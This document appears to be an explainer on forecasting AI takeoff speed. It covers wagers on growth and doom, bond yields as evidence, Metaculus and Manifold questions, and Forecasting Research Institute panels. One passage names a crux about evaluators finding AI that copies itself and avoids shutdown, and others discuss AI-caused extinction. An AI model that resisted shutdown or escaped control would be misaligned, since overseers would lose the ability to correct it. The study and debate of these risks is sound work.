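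Tickets are less informative about AI risk because they gain value only from disasters the shelter would help people survive. A mine might get its occupants through a pandemic or a nuclear war, but it would probably not protect them from a vastly superhuman AI that wanted them dead. A takeoff lasting hours would also leave little time to get there. Ticket prices might therefore reflect the risk of AI-assisted wars and plagues but not the risk of Yudkowsky's scenario. *futarchy xrisks and near misses* argues more broadly that people are irrational about such risks and that markets do little to correct this, even with refuge tickets.

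### Betting on growth

Bets on economic growth avoid some of these problems, because an economy can grow very fast while the bettors are still alive and still care about money. In August 2026, after an exchange on X, five people agreed to the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 on fast growth, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each. The economist Benjamin Moll staked $40,000 against them, and Andrew Ho staked $200,000. With $60,000 staked against $240,000, the break-even probability of fast growth is 60/300, or 20%.

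The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter through the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15% above its previous peak, defined as the highest quarterly figure from at least a year earlier. Using the peak as the baseline means a rebound from a recession doesn't count. If official statistics ever include AI systems in the population, the bettors will still count only humans. They adjust the stakes for inflation. They have put no money in escrow, which avoids the cost of locking up capital for seven years but means the winners must trust the losers to pay.

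Growth of 15% a year doubles an economy in about five years. On Christiano's path, world growth would have to pass 15% before it reached the 19% needed for a four-year doubling, and the US would probably be among the first countries to get there. The fast-growth side would therefore probably win the bet if a slow takeoff were well under way by 2033, but it would win nothing in Yudkowsky's scenario, where growth stays ordinary until everyone suddenly dies.

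This makes the bet more informative about speed than the doom bets. If, to use made-up numbers, a qualifying quarter has a 30% chance on the slow-takeoff view and a 5% chance on the foom view, then seeing one would be 2.6 bits of evidence for slow takeoff. If none occurs and people are still around, that is less than half a bit of evidence for foom, and a late slow takeoff would explain the result just as well.

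Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made a bet with Caplan that covers a wider range of outcomes. Under the terms in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan pays Karnofsky $5,000 if world output in any year through 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Karnofsky pays Caplan $1,000, so Karnofsky breaks even on average if his chance of winning is one in six. Caplan is the judge, and he has promised to count production that official figures miss, such as goods that AI systems make in space for their own purposes.

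Quadrupling in twenty years requires growth of only about 7.2% a year, or one doubling every ten years. Karnofsky could therefore win whether takeoff in Christiano's sense is fast, slow or never happens. He meant the bet to cover anything "extremely crazy", which makes it nearly useless for distinguishing between the views on takeoff speed. If either man dies before the bet is settled, no money is owed and only the title of winner remains, so the bet would pay nothing if humanity went extinct.

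| Bet | Break-even probability | If a slow takeoff comes in time and people survive | If sudden extinction comes in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan–Yudkowsky | 35% at a 2% real rate | Caplan collects | Yudkowsky has already had $100 |
| Caplan–Colburn | 46% at a 2% real rate | Caplan collects | Colburn has already had $250 |
| Caplan–Karnofsky | 17% | Karnofsky collects if output quadruples | Nobody pays |
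| 2026 growth bet | 20% | The fast-growth side probably collects | Nobody pays |

### The argument from interest rates

If a loan is a bet against doom, the bond market is a large collection of such bets. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that bond prices already reflect what investors expect from AI.

They start from the reasons people have for saving. Someone who expects to be far richer in ten years has little need of an extra dollar then, and would sooner spend it now or even borrow. Someone who expects to be dead has no need of it at all. In both cases fewer people want to lend and more want to borrow, so real interest rates should rise until enough people are willing to lend. The standard formula is

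r = ρ + σg

where r is the real interest rate, g is the growth rate of consumption, ρ is how heavily people discount the future, including the chance that they won't live to see it, and σ is how strongly they prefer steady consumption to a sharp rise. With σ = 1 and ρ = 1%, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. A 10% yearly risk of extinction would add roughly ten points through ρ.

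Chow and colleagues also built a model in which transformative AI has some chance of arriving each year. If it arrives, it has a 15% chance of killing everyone and an 85% chance of raising growth to 30%. With Ajeya Cotra's timeline estimates, which came to about a 45% chance of arrival by 2043, the model gave a 30-year real interest rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% with no prospect of such AI. An even chance of arrival within ten years would add 6.5 percentage points. The actual rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. They concluded that either investors thought short timelines very unlikely or the market was badly wrong.

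Their evidence that interest rates rise with expected growth comes from inflation-linked bonds. Payments on these bonds rise with consumer prices, so their yields measure real rates fairly directly. In the US, Britain, Canada and Australia, higher yields tended to come before faster growth over the next decade or two, though the periods overlap and there are few independent observations. Surveys of forecasters in 89 countries gave a similar result.

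There is much less evidence on extinction risk than on growth. "Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates" cites almost no evidence of how extinction risk affects interest rates and relies on studies of individuals instead. In Malawi, for example, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their expected lives.

### Yields since then

Real yields have risen a good deal since 2022. The ten-year real yield was 2.91% on December 2, according to EconoTimes. Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026) reported that the real yield at an August auction of 30-year inflation-linked Treasury bonds was the highest in nearly 25 years. That is about 1.4 percentage points above the 30-year level at the end of 2022. If expectations of AI explained the whole increase, they would have added slightly more than the 1.1 points that Chow and colleagues'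 model adds for a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043.

Expectations about AI probably explain only part of this year's rise in long-term yields. Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, showed that the rise in ten-year yields was mostly in real rates rather than expected inflation, which is consistent with the theory that expecting faster growth raises real rates. A strategist at JPMorgan Private Bank told Reuters that investors might be expecting an AI productivity boom (Yasmin 2026, *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*). Analysts at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long yields to AI, mostly through growth expectations, and thought inflation and government deficits mattered more (The News International 2026, *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher*). AI can also raise yields without anyone expecting explosive growth, because the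 companies building data centers are borrowing heavily. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, linked the rise in real borrowing costs to bond sales by AI companies and governments.

Studies of how markets react to AI news make the evidence harder to interpret. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term Treasury yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The declines were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner. In a simple version of the standard model, the average release would have lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome,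 such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points.

In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) added up the changes in their estimates of the long-run real rate over the three-day windows around such releases. The estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points, although the rate had risen by about one point since 2020. News about the US budget accounted for only about a fifth of the rise, and Christensen and Rudebusch call the rest a puzzle. Investors may, however, change their minds about AI gradually, on days without such releases.

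The pattern has continued this autumn. Ten-year yields fell by 0.09 percentage points on October 15, 2026, despite two reports of unexpectedly high inflation. *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (Yardeni, 2026) describes the episode as an AI scare. If the theory is right, investors who feared extinction would have sold bonds, which pushes yields up.

### Why good news about AI might lower rates

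One possible reason is uncertainty. AI might make people much richer or leave them without a job, and cautious people save against the second possibility. Chow and colleagues accept this and give a version of the formula that subtracts half the variance of growth when σ = 1. A standard deviation of 10 percentage points in growth would lower the real rate by only half a point, but one of 40 points would lower it by eight. Andrews and Farboodi, however, found that changes in uncertainty explained little of the movement they measured.

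Who gets the gains from AI may matter more. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) summarizes a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. If AI enriches the owners of risky assets, the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may expect to consume less. Chow and colleagues had replied to a simpler version of this objection that the wealthy have the most influence on asset prices, and that 30% growth could hardly leave everyone else behind. That reply is less convincing at 11% growth, and it assumes that the wealthy set the price of government bonds as well as shares. Theory alone doesn't settle whether interest rates would rise or fall. In an earlier model by Maresca (2025), households race to accumulate wealth before transformative AI arrives, which pushes rates up.

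Other explanations concern the bonds themselves or the goods people buy. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest that faster growth would make government debt safer by improving the government's finances, which would lower yields even as investors became more optimistic. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that economic growth "is not really one thing." Chow and colleagues concede a related point, that if AI keeps producing new goods people want, people may value extra money as much as ever and keep saving, but they note that the risk of extinction would still raise rates.

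If the market is wrong, someone should be able to profit by shorting bonds, which pays off when yields rise. Christiano has written that he did this with 30-year government bonds. A 1.4-point rise in yields cuts the price of a typical fund of long inflation-linked bonds by roughly a quarter, so anyone who shorted such a fund at the end of 2022 has probably done well, whether or not AI caused the rise. In a foom, the trade might never pay off, because investors might notice nothing until too late. Chow and colleagues answer that someone who expects this can still borrow cheaply and spend the money now. But few people can borrow for thirty years at the government's rate, so believers in foom have little power to correct the price.

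### Can rates tell a slow takeoff from a late one?

Chow and colleagues say that their argument is the same for fast and slow takeoffs. A thirty-year yield depends on how much wealth people expect to have within thirty years and whether they expect to be alive, and much less on how fast the takeoff is within that period.

In principle, investors could infer the expected path of growth by comparing bonds of different lengths. The simple formula, with σ = 1 and ρ = 1% and ignoring compounding, shows how. In a slow takeoff, growth might be 2% a year for five years and then 18% a year for five years. In a late, sudden one, it might be 2% a year for nine years and then 82% in the tenth. Growth averages 10% a year over the decade in both cases, so a ten-year bond yields 11% in both. A nine-year bond would yield about 10% before the slow takeoff and only 3% before the late, sudden one.

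That works only if investors know the date. If they think a sudden jump is equally likely in any year, expected growth rises smoothly with the length of the bond, much as it would before a slow takeoff. Actual yields are far from either pattern. In August 2026 the real yield was about 2.1% on the bond due in 2029 and just under 3% on the thirty-year bond. Ordinary compensation for holding long bonds could explain that gap.

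Changes in rates over time might eventually provide more evidence. In a slow takeoff, investors would have years to watch output accelerate, and long-term real rates should climb well past anything in the modern record while the bond market was still working. In Yudkowsky's scenario, rates could stay ordinary until the last day. Such a climb would therefore count in favor of Christiano, but both men would expect low rates if takeoff were still a long way off.

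## Metaculus, Manifold and panels of forecasters

Someone who writes a forecasting question can ask directly how long the transition will take, whereas bond yields can't be used to tell a slow takeoff from a late one. Anyone can answer on Metaculus, which scores each person's accuracy over time, as The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* explains. Forecasters there can predict events decades away without locking up money, but they also lose no money by being careless. On Manifold, traders who stake more play money move the price more. Researchers who run panels choose the participants themselves, and usually ask them to explain their forecasts and argue about them.

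### From weak AGI to superintelligence

In December 2021 a Metaculus user asked how many months would pass between the first "weak" AGI and the first superintelligent AI (casens, 2021, *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*). The count starts when a single system can pass four tests: a fairly easy Turing test, a set of common-sense language puzzles, the mathematics section of the SAT, and the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, which it must learn within 100 hours of play. The count stops when an AI can do any task as well as the best humans of 2021, or can learn to within a week. The tasks include Nobel-level science, professional sport and serving food, though the AI may design robots for the physical ones.

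| Date | Median gap | Middle half of the forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 42.2 months | 12–142 months | 283 |
| July 2025 | 29.9 months | 8–120 months | 320 |
| October 2025 | 32.8 months | 9–135 months | 332 |
| Second half of 2026 | 28.1 months | 8–117 months | 357 |

These figures suggest that a jump within hours is unlikely. In July 2025 Metaculus's combined forecast gave only a 1.2% chance to a gap of less than a day, and ten times as much to a gap of more than fifty years. But weak AGI is a low starting point. Yudkowsky's foom begins when an AI becomes good enough to redesign itself, and a system that can pass SAT mathematics and play an old video game may be a long way from that. A gap of 28 months between the two milestones could fit his view if nearly all the improvement came in the last weekend, and Christiano's if progress was steady. Only an extreme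 result, such as a gap of two weeks or ten years, would strongly favor one of them.

The count has not begun, because in the second half of 2026 Metaculus still listed weak AGI as unachieved. Its forecasters' median date was September 2027, although in 2023 they had expected it in January 2026. AI has since proved the Riemann hypothesis, so the delay probably has more to do with the need to put one system through all four tests than with any lack of ability. If weak AGI really arrived in 2025 but Metaculus dates it to 2027, the recorded gap will be two years too short, and takeoff will look faster than it was.

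Matthew Barnett posted a companion question about a superintelligent "oracle", which has to answer questions but need not act in the world. In late 2024 the median gap in Barnett, *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be*, was 19.7 months, less than half the figure for full superintelligence. A shorter gap makes sense because the oracle has less to do. But by October 2025 forecasters gave the oracle a 25% chance of taking more than 159 months, and full superintelligence a 25% chance of taking more than 135. This makes less sense, because an AI that can do everything could presumably also answer questions, so the oracle should not take longer.

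Adding the gap to Metaculus's dates creates a similar problem. Weak AGI in September 2027 plus 28 months gives superintelligence in January 2030. But the median date for "general AI", a harder milestone than weak AGI that still falls short of superintelligence, is November 2030. Part of the mismatch arises because adding the medians of lopsided forecasts doesn't give the median of their sum, which would be later than January. The two questions also had different groups of forecasters, 357 for the gap and about 1,900 for general AI.

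The gap between the two AGI dates is itself some evidence about takeoff speed. In October 2025, on the page for Anthony (2020), *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, the medians for weak and general AI were 68 months apart. The gap on Metaculus was about 56 months by June 2026 and 38 months later that year. Forecasters now expect AI to cross this part of the human range in a little over half the time they expected a year earlier. Some of that change may reflect progress in robotics, since the general AI question includes a physical assembly task, but both takeoff camps would recognize the length of this gap as part of their disagreement.

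### Forecasts of output

Metaculus also has a question that uses Christiano's test, *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018). In April 2025, 221 forecasters gave a 57% chance that a four-year doubling of world output would come before the first one-year doubling, and the figure was the same that autumn. On a milder version, Metaculus' *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022), 45 people gave 61%.

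Forecasters on another question, Kiely (2020), *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles*, gave only a 43% chance to any four-year doubling before 2050. This is consistent with the first result if its 57% for slow takeoff assumes that output takes off at all. In that case, the chance of a slow takeoff by 2050 is about 0.57 × 0.43, or 25%, and the chance of a fast one is about 18%. The 18% leaves out Yudkowsky's main scenario, in which everyone dies. Forecasters would receive no Metaculus score in that scenario, so those who want a good score should answer as though people will survive.

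The doubling test and the gap in months measure different things, so a takeoff can be fast by one and slow by the other. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* explains how AI could improve gradually for years while it is too small a part of the economy for anyone to notice its effect on GDP. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI produces 0.1% of world output and that its output quadruples each year, while everything else grows at 3%. Total output then grows by about 3%, 4%, 7%, 19%, 58% and 142% in successive years. AI's growth rate stays constant, but the whole economy's growth rate rises from 7% to 142% in three years. This is a borderline case on Christiano's test, because the first one-year doubling begins slightly before the first four-year doubling is complete.

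Output could also lag behind, because a superintelligent AI might exist for some time before anyone builds enough robots, factories and power plants for it to use. Metaculus forecasters seem to expect such a lag. In October 2025 their median forecast was 3.4 years from AGI to the first year of 25% growth, and they gave a 58% chance of a year of 30% growth within fifteen years on Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow by at* (2020). On a newer question, 35 forecasters put growth five years after AGI at 7.4%, well short of the 19% a four-year doubling requires. Combined with the 28-month gap, this forecast would mean that machines outdo the best humans at everything while the economy takes almost ten years to double. That is possible, but the forecasters on each question probably weren't considering the others.

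### Manifold's markets

Traders on Manifold have bet on takeoff speed more directly. Manifold's *When will a fast take-off scenario occur* defines a fast takeoff as superintelligence and major disruption within six months of the first AGI. In February 2026 it had about 20 traders, who priced a fast takeoff before 2030 at 20% and "after 2030 or never" at 84%. Those two outcomes can't both happen, so traders could have made an easy profit from prices that added up to 104%, but none had done so.

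The 20% also mixes speed with timelines. A trader who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving before 2030 would agree with the price if they thought a fast takeoff would follow 40% of the time, and so would a trader who gives AGI a 25% chance and thinks a fast takeoff would follow 80% of the time. The price alone doesn't show which of these views traders hold, and "never" covers both a slow takeoff and no AGI.

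The creator of another market on Manifold tried to avoid this by asking only about the interval. Users vote every month on whether weak AGI exists and, in a separate poll, whether superintelligence does. The interval starts in the first month that "yes" wins the AGI poll, and the market resolves NO if seven or more months pass before "yes" wins the superintelligence poll. The polls define neither term, except to say that the system need not handle physical objects. So the market measures how quickly a few hundred enthusiasts change their minds, which may have little to do with how quickly AI improves. The creator of Manifold's *Which AI future will we get* acknowledged a similar weakness, calling the market "as much an opinion poll as a prediction market." He plans to use the market's own prices to help decide who won, so traders are partly betting on how other traders will bet.

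A third approach is to bet on what Yudkowsky will say. In Manifold's *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying*, 22 traders gave a 46% chance that he would publicly admit he was wrong about doom. The question applies once AI systems earn a larger share of world output than human workers, and he then has two years to make an unambiguous statement. If everyone dies in that time, the market resolves "N/A", which cancels all trades and returns the stakes.

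That clause keeps the risk of extinction from affecting the price. Suppose one trader thinks there is a 90% chance that everyone will die, a 5% chance that Yudkowsky will admit error and a 5% chance that he won't. Another is certain that people will survive and gives an admission a 50% chance. Both should value the contract at 50%, because the first trader gets a refund if everyone dies and faces even odds otherwise. If the clause were deleted and extinction counted as NO, the first trader's probability of YES would fall to 5%. But the price that trader should pay would hardly change, because the extra winnings from betting NO would arrive when nobody could spend them. The list *AI Doom Markets* includes a market on whether an AI that had wiped out humanity would resolve the relevant markets correctly.

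### The 2022 tournament

Panels avoid some of these problems because their organizers can reward people for forecasts without waiting until 2100. The largest was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other risks. Over four stages, they made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. The organizers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

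The experts and superforecasters barely converged, despite months of discussion. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of the institute's results, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Rose Hadshar, who analyzed the AI forecasts with the institute, found that the two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other subject.

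| Forecast in 2022 (median) | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| World output in some year by 2100 is over 15% above its previous peak | 2.75% | 19% |
| The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms by 2100 that AGI exists | 75% | 85% |
| Date of "advanced AI" | 2060 | 2046 |

The superforecasters thought AGI would probably exist by 2100 but gave less than 3% to even one year of 15% growth by then, so they expected neither Yudkowsky's jump nor Christiano's doubling. By contrast, Metaculus forecasters gave 43% to a four-year doubling by 2050, even though that would require at least one year of about 19% growth and the deadline is fifty years earlier. The Metaculus figure is from three years later, when AI had improved a great deal, but people who choose to answer questions about explosive growth are probably also more inclined than most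 to expect it.

The small probabilities are also unreliable. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance to "transformative AI" by 2070, which the survey defined as a year of more than 15% growth. They gave a 3% chance to the same growth by 2100, although thirty extra years can't make it less likely. The experts made the same mistake, giving 16% by 2070 and 10% by 2100. Differences of a few percentage points in these forecasts don't mean much, but the gap between the groups is too large to dismiss because of these inconsistencies.

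### How accurate the forecasters were

By September 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reported that both groups had underestimated AI, superforecasters more so. Superforecasters had given the IMO gold medal result a 2.3% probability, and AI experts had given it 8.6%. Across that result and three tests of language models, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and AI experts gave them 24.6%.

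The IMO result alone favors the experts by a likelihood ratio of 3.7, or nearly two bits, which is more than the one bit Yudkowsky won from Christiano on the same event. The four results are not independent, since rapid progress in language models lay behind all of them, so their combined ratio is much lower than the roughly 65 to one that multiplying them would give. The forecasts were also about when AI would reach fixed scores, so an expert who expected AI to improve faster in the early 2020s could still have expected the step from human level to superintelligence to take decades.

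The experts weren't better forecasters in general, either. Both groups overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, and their accuracy over all 38 questions was nearly identical. Individual forecasters failed to beat the simple rules of assuming that nothing changes or that the current trend continues. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it didn't clearly beat extending the trend. Yudkowsky had told Christiano that good short-range forecasters mostly extend trends, and these forecasters might have done better if they had stuck more closely to the trends.

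The correlations between participants' near-term accuracy and their estimates of risk by 2100 were all close to zero. Someone who gave extinction a 10% chance was about as likely to have forecast well as someone who gave it 0.1%, so the institute could not use accuracy to decide whose long-term views to trust, as it had hoped to do. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030.

More recent forecasts have erred in the same direction. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with events. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most and experts somewhat less, while the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd thought a good rule would have been to expect anything these leaders promised within 6 months to take 6 to 18 months.

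The institute's newer expert panel, which it surveys repeatedly over three years, may also have been too cautious. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, reported that the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of lab leaders' claims about imminent superintelligence. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, a year after the report came out. The medians also leave out much of the disagreement within the panel, since differences between experts accounted for about half of all the variation in its forecasts.

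The panel's best-known figure on pace was reported as a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, with AI writing prize-worthy novels and compressing years of research into days or weeks. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) pointed out that the institute had asked panelists what share of their *fellow panelists* would choose "rapid" as the best description of progress at the end of 2030. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate could still answer 23% if they expected that many colleagues to choose "rapid". The institute corrected its report, and readers thanked it for doing so in Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

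### Looking for a crux

After the 2022 tournament, the institute ran a more intensive project in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were skeptical. It published the results in March 2024. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. The concerned group were experts recommended by people in the effective altruism movement and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

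Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* that the skeptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 moved from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group went from 25% to 20%, though many participants said their views had changed for reasons other than the project's arguments. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each group could summarize the other's arguments well.

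The participants' main task was to find cruxes, mostly questions that would resolve by 2030 and change someone's mind about 2100. The researchers scored each one by its "value of information", which measures how far a person expects the answer to move their estimate. Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab* gives the example of Eve, who puts the probability of doom at 3% and thinks there is a 15% chance that a cyberattack will kill or injure at least a hundred people before 2030. If her estimate would still be 3% after such an attack, the question has no value of information for her, however terrible the attack. A second score, the "value of discrimination", measures how much the answer should narrow the gap between two people's estimates.

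One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. The skeptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would move them, and the concerned group would worry less if years passed without one. Rosenberg and colleagues expected a top crux to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 points out of 22.7 for the median pair. If evaluators found such capabilities, both groups would become more worried. The researchers also note that people who expected a single question to settle most of their disagreement would probably disagree less already.

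Near-term economic effects, the subject of several bets on AI, were weak cruxes. A participant who lost a bet on growth might keep much the same view of the risk.

The two groups disagreed most about what happens after powerful AI arrives. The skeptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force determining the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. Some skeptics thought that many tasks would still need people, or that AI would need strong physical abilities to have severe effects. Powerful AI might also remain under human control for a long time, so a late date doesn't necessarily mean a slow takeoff. Rosenberg and colleagues list the skeptics' expectations for superintelligence as a question that needs more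 research.
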